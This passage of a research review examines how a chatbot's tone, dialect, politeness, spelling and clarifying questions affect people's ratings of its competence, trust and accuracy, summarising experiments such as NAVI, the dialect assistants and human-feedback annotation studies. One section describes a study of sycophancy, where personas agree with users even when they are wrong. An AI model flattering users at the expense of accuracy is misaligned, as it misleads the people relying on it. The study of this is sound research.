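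The comparison has a weakness, because the original answers came from people doing their job while the rewritten ones were artificial. Rewriting can make a text awkward as well as change its register, and readers may have reacted to the awkwardness. A fairer test would also rewrite the originals in the same register, so that both versions had been rewritten.

### Chatbots that write in African American English or queer slang

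*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 498 Black Americans who used African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ people who used queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the color of a woman's watch. One simulated assistant offered help in standard American English, and the other used African American English or queer slang to match the participant. The researchers translated the assistants' phrases with GPT-4 and kept only those that at least four out of five checkers recognized as the intended variety.

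Participants saw only the assistant's introductory phrase, such as an offer to help and "I would say it's", and never its answer. They then chose between using the assistant's response and working out the answer themselves. The researchers told them they would earn points for accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. This design isolates the effect of wording on reliance, because participants had no answer to evaluate, but it can't show whether dialect changes how accurate an answer seems.

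The analysis covers the roughly 400 people in each group who recognized the assistant's language as intended. The table shows which assistant did better on each measure and by how many standard deviations.

| Measure | Speakers of African American English | Speakers of queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Standard English, by 0.12 | No significant difference |
| Trust | Standard English, by 0.19 | No significant difference |
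| Satisfaction | Standard English, by 0.20 | No significant difference |
| Lower frustration | Standard English, by 0.21 | Standard English, by 0.25 |
| Social presence (a sense of connection) | No significant difference | Queer slang, by 0.23 |
| Preferred assistant | Standard English, by 0.44 | No significant difference |

Speakers of African American English both trusted the standard English assistant more and relied on it more. The differences were small. If they follow a normal curve, a gap of 0.19 standard deviations means that about 58% of people trusted the standard English assistant more and 42% trusted the other one more. Speakers of queer slang felt more connected to the assistant that used it, but did not trust it or rely on it more. They relied slightly more on the standard English assistant, by 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.09).

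Individuals who trusted an assistant more tended to use its suggestions more often, but the relationship was weak, and satisfaction predicted reliance better than trust did. Even the strongest correlation between satisfaction and reliance, 0.44, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in reliance. A developer who asks people whether they trust a chatbot will therefore learn only a little about whether they use its answers.

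Basoah and colleagues did not include a competence scale, but some participants mentioned competence in their comments. One thought the standard English assistant sounded intelligent, whereas the dialect assistant seemed not to "know how to speak proper English". The researchers labeled only 1.6% of comments from this group as calling the dialect improper and 3.4% as calling the assistant unnatural, while 15.6% described the standard English assistant as easy to understand.

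### When a penalty for wording falls on a social group

A rater who knows only standard English can mistake a dialect form for a typo. Writers usually want to fix typos they notice, but a dialect form isn't a mistake. In the grammar of African American English, for example, "the help desk be open on Sundays" means that the desk is usually open on Sundays. A rater who corrects this to "is open" loses the sense of "usually". One who marks the answer as less accurate penalizes a group's language, because the facts are the same.

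A rater can have legitimate reasons to prefer standard English. Dialect may be harder for some users to follow, or may not suit a legal letter. One speaker of queer slang commented that there is "a time and a place" for slang and that this wasn't it. These reasons justify a lower score for clarity or fit, but not for correctness.

Hiring raters who speak the dialect won't necessarily remove the penalty, since the people who preferred standard English in this experiment spoke African American English themselves. They may have absorbed the idea that standard English sounds more professional, or be used to software that writes in it. But many of their comments suggest that they objected to the imitation. Some said that the assistant sounded like a joke or seemed to mock Black culture, and one particularly disliked the idea of a programmer who wasn't Black making it talk that way. Speakers of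 queer slang also complained that nobody uses slang so constantly, although nearly a third of that group's comments expressed positive emotions about the assistant that used it.

If raters mark dialect down because they think it sounds ignorant, a developer should discount that part of the score, or training on it will train the model to avoid dialect as if it were a defect. If they object to a company's machine imitating how they speak, the developer should take the low score seriously. An experiment could separate these reactions by showing two groups of raters the same correct and incorrect answers in dialect, telling one group that the answers came from a chatbot and the other that they came from a human speaker. Lower accuracy ratings from both groups would suggest prejudice against the dialect, while lower ratings from only the chatbot group would suggest an objection to the imitation.

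Penalties for spelling errors can also affect some groups more than others. Witchel and colleagues point out that people with multiple sclerosis may make more typing errors because of their illness. On a real forum, readers who distrust misspelled posts might therefore trust these patients less about their own disease.

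## Friendly and direct assistants in live conversation

Derner and colleagues compared a friendly version of the chatbot NAVI with a direct one. They asked participants to imagine arriving at the railway station of a foreign capital without their phone or documents. Participants had eight minutes to find out from NAVI which of 15 buildings on a map was their embassy.

Of the participants, 155 used the friendly version of NAVI, 157 used the direct version, and 158 clicked through written instructions without a chatbot. The chatbot users then answered 19 questions about their satisfaction with the conversation, for a total score between 19 and 133, and rated a few other statements from 1 to 7.

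| Measure | Friendly NAVI | Direct NAVI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right building | 76% | 62% | 0.01 |
| Satisfaction with the conversation (19–133) | 101.9 | 95.9 | 0.002 |
| "NAVI effectively helped me solve the task" (1–7) | 6.16 | 5.98 | 0.32 |
| The conversation felt natural (1–7) | 5.12 | 4.92 | 0.24 |
| Would have preferred to ask a human (1–7) | 3.79 | 3.94 | 0.43 |

Users of the friendly version were more satisfied, by 0.36 standard deviations. More of them also found the embassy, with 24% failing to get the right answer compared with 38% of those who used the direct version. Yet the two groups gave similar answers when asked how well NAVI had helped them, so someone who relied on that question alone could have concluded that the versions worked equally well.

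The helpfulness result does not rule out an effect of tone. The published test statistic implies that the friendly version scored about 0.11 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to +0.32. The true effect could therefore be zero, or nearly as large as the effect on satisfaction.

### Why the helpfulness rating missed the difference

Participants never learned whether they had chosen the right building. Someone who had confidently picked the wrong one had no reason to think NAVI had failed, and many of these people must have rated it well. The direct version's average helpfulness rating was 5.98, with a maximum of 7. Even if every successful user had given it a 7, the unsuccessful ones would have had to average about 4.3. Some successful users probably gave less than 7, so the unsuccessful ones probably averaged more than 4.3.

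Satisfaction was not clearly related to success either. Participants who found the embassy scored only 2.3 points higher on satisfaction than those who didn't, after adjustment for tone and other factors, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). People who used chatbots often were more satisfied with NAVI but less likely to find the embassy. Derner and colleagues suggest that frequent users may rely too much on a chatbot and check its directions against the map less.

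The satisfaction questionnaire also favors a sociable chatbot because it was written for conversations between people. It includes statements such as "I felt that we could laugh easily together" and asks whether NAVI wanted to get to know the user. A curt guide who gave perfect directions would lose points on these items. The six-point gap is about a third of a point per question, and the sociable questions may account for much of it.

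NAVI's users rated its helpfulness, which is fairly close to competence but not the same. The direct version helped users less, yet they rated it hardly any lower. If curtness makes people underrate a system, that rating should have been unfairly low. A rater who can't see how a task turned out may therefore overrate a blunt assistant as well as underrate it.

### Tone was not the only difference

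Derner and colleagues' instructions to the chatbot affected what it told people as well as how it spoke, although they describe the two versions as differing only in style. Users could go wrong at several places on the route. For example, there was more than one church, and the right one was the tallest. NAVI had four clues of this kind, which it was supposed to reveal only when asked.

Besides repeating directions and mentioning landmarks, the friendly version had instructions to make sure the user understood. The direct version had instructions to be "curt" and not to suggest any follow-up or clarification. The friendly version might therefore end a message with "Just ask if you're not sure which church I mean!", which also reveals that there is more than one church. A user of the direct version who didn't notice the second church might never think to ask.

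Derner and colleagues suggest that the friendly tone kept people engaged with the task, but tone made no significant difference to how many messages people sent. Persistence therefore doesn't explain the friendly version's advantage well, even though successful participants sent about 1.8 more messages than unsuccessful ones. The friendly version also wrote longer replies, and some of the extra words may have been useful.

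The group with written instructions did best. Derner and colleagues think chatbot users may have needed extra time and effort to compose questions and read the replies. But the written instructions also listed all four clues as separate steps, so nobody had to ask for them. The result is consistent with success depending largely on getting the clues, and it gives little evidence about whether chatbots are bad at giving directions.

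A fairer test of tone would add a curt version that gives the clues without being asked, with messages such as "Two churches. Take the taller one." If its users found the embassy as often as users of the friendly version, the missing clues would explain the original gap. If they still did worse, tone would be a more likely cause.

The experiment gives little reason to think that women are more sensitive than men to a chatbot's tone. According to the paper's abstract, the friendly version improved success only among women. The improvement was significant for women and not for men, but the difference between the two improvements was not significant (p = 0.14).

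### Varying warmth and competence separately

Researchers can try to vary friendliness and useful content independently if the two tend to go together. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, and did the same for competence. The nine combinations included a warm but incompetent chatbot and a cold but competent one. Fifty-eight people in Los Angeles, mostly students, tried all nine. They asked about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships, and rated the chatbot after every two exchanges.

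The table shows how many points each rating rose on a seven-point scale when the chatbot went from the minimal level to the medium and maximal levels.

| Rating | More competence: medium, maximal | More warmth: medium, maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | +2.47, +2.97 | +0.44, +0.40 |
| Trust | +1.97, +2.31 | +0.54, +0.60 |
| Usefulness | +2.56, +3.02 | +0.67, +0.53 |
| Perceived warmth | +1.12, +0.86 | +1.75, +2.83 |
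| Human-likeness | No significant effect | +1.02, +1.31 |

A warmer chatbot seemed slightly more competent, but the effect of warmth was less than a fifth as large as the effect of competence itself. Perceived competence rose by about 0.4 points from minimal to medium warmth and did not rise further with more warmth.

Warmth had a somewhat larger effect on trust, about a quarter the size of competence's effect. This effect did not detectably depend on how competent the chatbot was (p = 0.90 for the interaction), so warmth seems to have made people trust the incompetent versions more too. But the instructions defined warmth as including trustworthiness and sincerity as well as friendliness, so some of the warmer replies may have gained trust by sounding candid rather than polite.

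Competence affected ratings of warmth more than warmth affected ratings of competence. Participants rated the competent chatbot about a point warmer than the incompetent one, even though both were instructed to be equally warm. This could be a halo effect, because a useless answer annoys people and an annoyed rater may overlook its kind words. It could also be a reasonable judgment, since a chatbot that gives a vague answer to someone's relationship problem may not seem to care much.

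Kadambi and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct. Their instructions associated competence with intelligence, skill, efficiency and confidence, so an "incompetent" answer could have been wrong, badly organized or just hesitant. The large effect of competence on trust therefore doesn't show that participants recognized errors. As in the NAVI experiment, the replies were not matched pairs, so the cold ones may also have been less useful.

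Another 57 participants used chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what the user thinks and wants, and affective empathy means sharing the user's feelings. More cognitive empathy raised perceived competence by about 0.7 to 0.8 points, while affective empathy made no significant difference. Working out what the user wants probably also leads to a better answer, so the effect of cognitive empathy isn't just a matter of wording.

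### When the direct assistant also disagrees

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Its experiments are difficult to interpret as evidence about phrasing because a chatbot instructed to be frank may both speak bluntly and disagree with users, as blunt people often do.

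The researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions for three personas. The "objective" persona put accuracy before agreement, the "soft-sycophantic" one affirmed the user's views and raised concerns gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" one agreed even when the user was wrong. A fourth version, the baseline, had no added instructions.

In the first experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective persona 0.52 points lower than the baseline for trust on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). Trust here meant trust in its information and reasoning, which is close to perceived accuracy. The objective persona also scored 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 lower for satisfaction.

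In standard tests, all four versions of the model scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the baseline and 9% for the hard-sycophantic persona. The objective persona was the best of the four at keeping to correct answers, but participants trusted it least on average. They had little chance to see how well it did this because the policy questions had no agreed answers and the discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges.

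Phrasing may have contributed to the lower trust, but the objective persona differed from the baseline in several other ways:

- It had instructions to challenge weak reasoning and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Users may have distrusted it because they thought it was wrong about the policy.
- It had instructions to say when it was unsure. Someone who reads "I am not certain" may reasonably trust the claim that follows less.
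- It had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers brief, which could make it seem colder or leave out useful explanation.

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not vary agreement and tone independently. That would require a persona that disagrees warmly ("I can see why a shorter week appeals to you, but hospitals would need more staff") and one that agrees bluntly ("Correct. Shorter weeks reduce burnout."). If people trusted the warm persona less than the blunt one, disagreement would matter more than tone. The Münster experiments on polite and direct feedback isolate tone better, because the speaker identified the same faults in both conditions.

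Both sycophantic personas were instructed to be warm and validating, but neither earned significantly higher ratings than the baseline. One explanation is that the baseline was already very agreeable. In one set of questions, it sided with the user's stated opinion 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective persona and 90% for the hard-sycophantic one. Trust leveled off similarly in the ratings Kadambi and colleagues collected, where minimal warmth lowered trust but maximal warmth raised it no more than medium warmth did.

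The second experiment tested whether people benefited less from the objective persona. A different group of 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. Each person asked one of the four versions for at least two rounds of feedback and revised the drafts themselves. An AI grader that was not told which version had given the feedback scored the drafts from 0 to 5.

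The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average. Final quality did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.96), and the confidence interval rules out an advantage of more than about 0.2 points for the objective persona over the baseline. However, people who used the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for users of the soft-sycophantic one. Most participants described their English as advanced, so the emails may have been too easy for better feedback to make much difference.

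Participants in the writing experiment did not rate the assistant. The trust ratings came from different people doing a different task, so the results can't show that people distrusted an assistant whose advice worked just as well.

### Friendly words added to the same answer

Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer (2024), in *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*, isolated tone better by adding phrases to otherwise identical Twitter-style replies. Their 168 German-speaking participants read nine posts with a bot's replies and then rated the bot. In one post, someone complains that a new graphics card is making an unbearable noise. The bot explains that some cards whine under heavy load, which sounds unhealthy but does no harm.

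Each participant saw one of four versions. The bot gave only the explanation, added sympathy ("Oh no! I'm sorry to hear that."), first repeated the complaint as a question ("Your graphics card is making an unbearable noise?"), or did both. The table shows the average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Version | Warmth | Competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 2.29 | 5.45 | 4.99 |
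| With sympathy | 3.84 | 5.43 | 4.97 |
| With the complaint repeated | 2.63 | 5.15 | 4.77 |
| With both | 3.57 | 5.10 | 4.52 |

Sympathy alone raised warmth ratings by 1.64 standard deviations and made the bot seem more extraverted, agreeable and open, but ratings of competence and trust hardly changed. Because participants judged identical explanations, this is the cleanest test of friendly phrasing among these experiments, although they only read the bot's replies rather than talking to it.

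The result doesn't necessarily contradict the small effect of warmth that Kadambi and colleagues found. The average competence ratings with and without sympathy differ by 0.02 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.4 points either way, so a benefit of 0.2 or 0.3 points would be consistent with both studies. The studies also made different comparisons, because the plain explanation about the graphics card is neutral, whereas a chatbot instructed to be minimally warm may come across as cold. Neither study included insults, so a rude reply could still lower perceived competence by more.

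Heppner and colleagues also suggest that the null result arose because the bots had no clear task in which to prove themselves and gave only suitable replies. Participants had no failures to excuse or successes to credit, so tone may have had little influence on their judgment. Sympathy might have mattered more if the bot had given bad advice about the graphics card.

The null result is less convincing for repeating the complaint. The published tests compare all four versions at once, which makes the effect of one added feature harder to detect. If we average over the versions with and without sympathy, repeating the complaint lowered competence ratings by about 0.32 points (p ≈ 0.03) and trust ratings by about 0.34 (p ≈ 0.02). This is weak evidence, because the researchers measured ten qualities and did not report this comparison for competence or trust.

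However, such a penalty has a plausible explanation. Repeating the complaint tells users nothing new, which breaks Grice's maxim of quantity, and Heppner and colleagues themselves note that doing it in all nine replies sounds mechanical. The repetition was meant to show that the bot had understood the post, but participants may have taken it as a sign that the bot was following a script.

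## When the system does the asking: clarifying questions, alerts and requests

A request imposes on the user in a way that a plain reply does not. In Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness, the weight of such an imposition is a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much people in that culture think the request imposes. Heavier requests call for more softening. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022) found that people see humans as more distant from a robot than from another human, and as having more power over it. On this theory, a machine should have to ask more politely than a person would for the same favor.

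A system can soften a request only so far, because the user still has to understand it. Coelho et al. (2026) cite a 1984 account in which a polite request balances clarity against the need to avoid coercion. "Give me your date of birth" is clear but bossy. A gentler request such as "It would be lovely to know a little more about you" is too vague for users to know they should give a date.

A request can also reveal what the system doesn't know. A train-booking assistant that asks "Window or aisle?" lacks a fact that only the user has, but one that asks "Which country is Vienna in?" lacks a fact that a booking system should have. A rater who gives the second assistant a lower competence score is reacting to that gap in its knowledge, however politely it asks. *The social cost of maxims violation* (2021) reports that listeners also form impressions of human speakers from whether their remarks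 are relevant and informative.

### Whether a clarifying question looks like ignorance or care

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Each person made three decisions from a pool of six. The assistant asked half of the people two questions about their preferences before it presented a plan, and gave the other half a plan straight away.

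Each plan covered three parts of the decision, and for each part the instructions set a firm requirement and left a preference open. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves. Everyone received one plan that met all the requirements and two that broke one requirement each. The software assembled each plan from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance, so the assistant's questions could not reduce the number of errors. The questions did make the plans more personal, because the assistant followed participants' answers. When the assistant had not asked about a preference, the software chose one of the two options at random.

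| Measure | No questions | Two questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.020 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.043 |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.009 |
| Confidence in using the plan unchanged (0–100) | 61.1 | 68.1 | 0.032 |
| Time spent reviewing the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | 0.003 |
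| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |

Participants checked the plans less, so they seem to have taken the questions as a sign of care. They would probably have checked more closely if the questions had looked like ignorance.

The groups did not differ significantly on three questions about trust (all p ≥ 0.14). With 90 people per group, a p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, with a confidence interval extending about 0.3 on either side, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect on trust. Of the participants who had answered questions, 81% agreed that being asked made them trust the plan more. But as with typing errors, people's beliefs about how a feature affects them are a poor substitute for comparing groups.

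The assistant may also have earned its higher score for understanding, because it followed the preferences people had just expressed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of a better-fitting plan. It could help to add a third group of people who state their preferences in the first message and receive a matching plan without any questions. If they felt just as well understood, the fit of the plan would explain the result.

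If we count any request for a change as flagging an error, signal detection theory can roughly separate how well participants spotted errors from how readily they objected. People who had answered no questions flagged 61% of the faulty plans and 39% of the correct ones, for a sensitivity (d') of 0.56 and a threshold (c) of zero. People who had answered questions flagged 48% and 24%, for a sensitivity of 0.66 and a threshold of +0.38. The questions made people more reluctant to object but hardly changed how well they told faulty plans from correct ones. Some of this reluctance was reasonable, because requests based on personal taste fell from 19% of plans to 11%.

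The extra acceptance came mostly when the error was in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about. For example, a participant might say she wants to fit the lock herself, and the assistant then recommends that, with a mounting bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. When the error was in a part like this, participants accepted 60% of the faulty plans. When it was elsewhere, they accepted 43%, close to the 39% among people who had answered no questions. They also named the error less often in their requests for changes (23% against 37%).

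However, these were good questions. The researchers generated 54 candidates with GPT-5, rated them and kept the best 18, and 91% of participants agreed that the questions they received were relevant. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which poor clarifying questions hindered people's searches, but did not test poor questions themselves.

### Alerts that leave something unsaid

An alert also makes a demand on users, because it interrupts them and prompts them to act. It can breach convention by giving too little information, which may make users wonder whether the system has missed something. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) raises the concern that users might trust the system's competence less and ignore an alert if it omits a detail.

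In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) had 40 people play a guessing game with messages that supposedly came from ChatGPT. In one round, players might see a red square, a red circle and an object of another color, and receive the message "red". They knew the sender could say "circle" but had no word for "square". If the sender chooses words sensibly, "red" must mean the square, because someone who meant the circle would have said "circle". Players divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely each was to be the one the sender meant.

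With ChatGPT as the sender, players gave the intended object an average of 60.4 points. In an earlier experiment with the same game, players gave it 70.8 points when they thought an adult had sent the message and 56.8 when they thought a four-year-old had. A player who took the message literally and guessed between the two red objects would give it about 50. Above that baseline, ChatGPT got only half as much credit for careful wording as the adult, yet most players rated its ability to do the necessary reasoning very highly. Because the adult score comes from a separate experiment, differences between the groups of players could account for some of the gap. Still, raters can apparently consider a system competent and doubt that it chose its words carefully.

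Das and colleagues tested whether this happens when people have to act quickly. Their 114 participants watched 24 constantly changing numbers for four delivery drones and clicked any number that became critical. A briefing before each scene told them about some of the upcoming problems. For 56 people, a voice assistant announced problems in full ("drone 3, battery low") until time ran out. For the other 58, the assistant took the briefing into account. It often said only "battery low" when the listener could work out which drone it meant, and used the time saved to warn about other problems.

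People who received the shorter alerts made a correct first click 92.7% of the time, although the words alone would have led them to the right number only 29% of the time. They caught 85.8% of all problems, compared with 78.5% for users of the assistant that spelled everything out, and called their assistant helpful in 92.9% of scenes, compared with 83.8%. Ratings of competence and trust did not reliably differ between the two groups.

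A penalty could still exist. With fewer than 60 people per group, the margin of error would be about 0.37 standard deviations either way, even if the two averages were identical. The assistant with shorter alerts was also more useful. It warned people about 94% of the problems missing from their briefing, compared with 38% for the other assistant, and this may have made up for any doubts about its wording. Das and colleagues note that the assistants differed in which problems they mentioned, when they mentioned them, and how fully they described them. A cleaner test would have both assistants warn about the same problems at the same moments.

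Participants' general attitudes made a clearer difference to their competence ratings. Those who thought AI tools were good communicators gave their own assistant an average of 5.71 points, while the others gave theirs 4.95. If a company has different people rate two systems, it could easily mistake a gap like this for a difference between the systems.

The cooperative setting may explain why people were more willing to work out what the assistant left unsaid than they were in the guessing game. In the story, they and the assistant had received the same briefing, so they had good reason to think it was relying on what they knew. One participant enjoyed working out the answers, but another complained that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down". "Battery low" gives too little information, and so breaks Grice's maxim of quantity, only if the listener hasn't already heard enough to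 understand it.

### Requests that are too polite

Bowman and colleagues studied requests that impose on people more personally. They built three chatbots for mood logging, in which people regularly record how they feel, often as part of therapy. The direct chatbot said "Rate your mood on a scale of 1-5." The apologetic one began with "Sorry to bother you, but would you mind", and the friendly one with "Great to see you!" Thirty-nine young adults tried all three, pretending each time that they were having a mildly pleasant day.

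| Average rating (1–7) | Direct | Apologetic | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 5.13 | 5.64 | 6.05 |
| Trust | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.21 |
| Liking | 3.46 | 3.97 | 4.77 |
| "How much do you feel the agent cares about you?" | 3.15 | 3.62 | 4.33 |
| Satisfaction | 3.92 | 4.26 | 5.08 |

Participants rated the friendly chatbot higher than the direct one on every measure in the table. Their trust in it was 0.88 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 1.43). The apologetic chatbot also seemed more polite than the direct one, but it did not score significantly higher on trust, liking or any of the other seven qualities participants rated. Participants did not rate the chatbots' competence.

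In interviews, many participants called the apologetic chatbot condescending, sarcastic or passive-aggressive. They pointed out that people who install a mood-logging app want to log their mood, so the chatbot was apologizing for doing its job. Brown and Levinson's sum helps explain the irritation. Speakers normally apologize for heavy impositions, so apologizing for a small one breaks that convention and implies that the request is more of a nuisance than it is.

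But the apologetic chatbot also ended with "That wasn't too hard was it", which is a judgment about the user and could hurt someone who had just described a terrible day. Some of the complaints about condescension were about this line, so those complaints don't show that softer requests in general sound condescending. A fairer version would keep the apology and leave out comments on how hard the task was.

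Some participants distrusted the friendly chatbot, even though it had the highest average rating for trust. When it said that an answer "would be helpful for me to know", one of them wondered what it was doing with the data. On the scale of epistemic trustworthiness, this doubt about the chatbot's motives would lower its scores for integrity or benevolence rather than expertise.

The right amount of politeness also depends on whether the system is working normally. Bowman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a virtual driving assistant's politeness improved the experience in normal driving but made it worse when something failed. A driver who needs to take the wheel has little use for polite phrasing. They also describe a study of a malfunctioning robot vacuum cleaner whose politeness mattered more to people who treat machines socially than to those who see them as tools. Raters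 could therefore disagree about the same request because they want different things from a machine.

### Robots that ask people for help

Robots sometimes get stuck and need a passerby to open a door or move an obstacle. Srinivasan and Takayama (2016), in *Help Me Please*, compared four ways for a robot to ask: directly, with friendly politeness, with deferential politeness, or by hinting. Bowman and colleagues report that people were more willing to help the friendly robot than the direct one, and considered its request more appropriate than the direct request or the hint. Friendly and deferential requests did not differ significantly.

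Bowman and colleagues report findings on willingness and appropriateness, but not on competence. Other experiments on requests have a similar focus. *Robots Asking for Favors* compares direct and indirect requests from familiar and unfamiliar robots, and its abstract lists persuasiveness, trustworthiness and willingness to help as the outcomes. Bowman and colleagues also describe a virtual reality experiment by Zojaji and colleagues in which a character invited people to join a small group. Direct and polite invitations were about equally persuasive, but people rated the direct ones worse on questions about losing face.

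Willingness to help a robot is a poor measure of how competent people think it is, because they may help it because it looks helpless. Willingness can also depend on who asks. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* describes work by Yamamoto and colleagues in which people complied with a request when a human made it through a remote dialog system but ignored it when the robot made it.

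Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* that a robot that rarely asks may fail at its tasks, while one that asks too often or at bad times may annoy people. Someone who rates a single request would miss this annoyance, because the tenth request of the morning may have the same wording as the first.

### How little is known about badly phrased requests

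None of these three studies included a misspelled, ungrammatical or insulting request, so they provide almost no evidence about badly phrased ones. The clarifying questions were well written, and the drone alerts were brief but well formed. Even the direct mood-logging chatbot scored 5.13 out of 7 for politeness.

The closest evidence comes from experiments with the agent Angela, who mostly asked people questions. Her corrected typos did not lower ratings of her competence, but the experiments did not compare typos in requests with typos in answers.

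A spelling mistake in an answer may make users doubt the facts, while one in a request could make them doubt that the system will handle their reply properly or that the request is genuine. "Plese enter you're card number" looks like a scam, and a user who refuses to answer may have no opinion about how well the system knows train timetables. A low trust rating could then reflect fear of fraud rather than low perceived competence.

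A train-booking assistant would be a good way to test this. The assistant would ask every participant for the same necessary information, in wording that was plain, misspelled, rude or excessively apologetic. Participants would rate its competence before and after it booked the ticket, and half of the bookings would be wrong. The first ratings would show how much the wording matters when users have little else to judge by. The second would show whether a correct booking makes up for a clumsy request, and whether a polite request makes users more forgiving of a wrong booking.

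## Answers shown out of context or in an unsure tone: the Cohere annotation study

A polite, well-spelled and true answer can still be irrelevant to the question. If someone asks whether 2100 will be a leap year and gets advice on pruning roses, the reply breaks Grice's maxim of relation, even if every sentence in it is correct. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters can judge relevance and truth separately, and whether an assertive or unsure tone changes how many errors they report. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, and two of its authors worked at Cohere, which also made two of the models they tested.

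Most experiments on rudeness, typos and warmth asked people how competent or trustworthy a system seemed, but the Cohere study asked raters whether particular answers contained errors, and the researchers checked some of the answers themselves. That makes it the closest test of whether breaking convention distorts judgments of correctness.

### Ten yes-or-no questions

In the first experiment, crowdworkers read texts from four language models, along with reference texts by human writers. The prompts asked for a summary of a news article, a description of a product based on its specifications, or instructions for an everyday task. Raters answered yes or no to ten questions about each text:

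- Is it harmful or offensive?
- Does it contain grammar or spelling mistakes?
- Does it go beyond what a chatbot can do, for example by offering to make a phone call?
- Does it repeat itself?
- Does it refuse a reasonable request?
- Does it ignore the format or length that the prompt asked for?
- Is it off topic?
- Is it factually incorrect?
- Does it misrepresent information from the request?
- Does it contradict itself?

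A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. In total, the raters produced 4,440 annotations of 900 texts, including quality checks.

Refusals lowered the overall scores most, while factual errors and misrepresentations had a much smaller effect. A company that collects only a single quality score could therefore fail to notice that a model often gets facts wrong. Spelling and grammar mistakes were too rare for the experiment to show how much they affect the scores.

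Seeing the list of questions also influenced raters. The people who looked for errors also scored overall quality, and their scores matched the errors more closely than the scores from people who had not seen the list.

### Correct answers under the wrong prompt

To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a model's answer to a prompt with the same model's answer to a different prompt. Raters gave the mismatched answer a lower score more than 97% of the time. Since the same model wrote both answers, the mismatched ones should contain about as many false statements as the others. Under the instructions, correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality and self-contradiction and fail only on relevance.

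| Error type | Should the wrong prompt matter? | Did raters mark mismatched answers down? |
|---|---|---|
| Off topic | Yes | Yes |
| Misrepresents the request | Yes | Yes |
| Factually incorrect | No | Yes |
| Contradicts itself | No | Yes |
| Repeats itself | No | No |
| Refuses the request | No | No |
| Ignores the format | Only if the prompt sets one | No |

Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression of an answer makes raters more inclined to see errors of every kind, as in the halo effect. The table fits this explanation fairly well, because the impression seems to have affected judgments that take effort but not those that raters can make at a glance. Raters agreed with one another much more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

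The raters also had little time to look anything up, although the instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on two answers and all the questions about them.

Another explanation is that raters used the prompt as evidence. A rater checking a summary would compare it with the news article in the prompt, which wouldn't support a summary of a different article. An irrelevant answer also suggests that the model misunderstood the request, in which case it might well have its facts wrong too. If so, the raters reasoned sensibly, even though they ignored the instructions.

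Some of the mismatched answers may have become false, because much of a product description changes meaning with the prompt. "It has a 12-hour battery" could be true of the phone in the original prompt and false of the kettle in the new one, whereas a sentence like "2100 is not a leap year" means the same under any prompt.

Self-contradiction is harder to explain this way, since it depends only on the answer. Raters still reported more of it in mismatched answers, which is the best evidence that a first impression spread to their other judgments. However, some raters may have interpreted the question loosely and reported conflicts with the prompt. Raters also always saw the mismatched answer next to a fitting one, and the contrast may have made it look worse than it would have alone.

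A cleaner test would put self-contained statements, half of them false, under unrelated prompts and make the facts easy to check. It could then distinguish harsher raters from less accurate ones.

### Errors in assertive and unsure answers

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers with system prompts, which are instructions the model receives before the user's request and raters don't see. One told the model to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another told it to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". A third asked for simple language and a fourth for complex language, while the baseline had no such instruction. Five models wrote 1,500 answers, and crowdworkers supplied 7,200 annotations. As before, one group marked errors and another scored overall quality. A third group rated how assertive and complex the answers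 were.

Because a change of tone could also change the number of real errors, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The published percentages imply about 60 answers per version. The table excludes answers in which the model refused the request.

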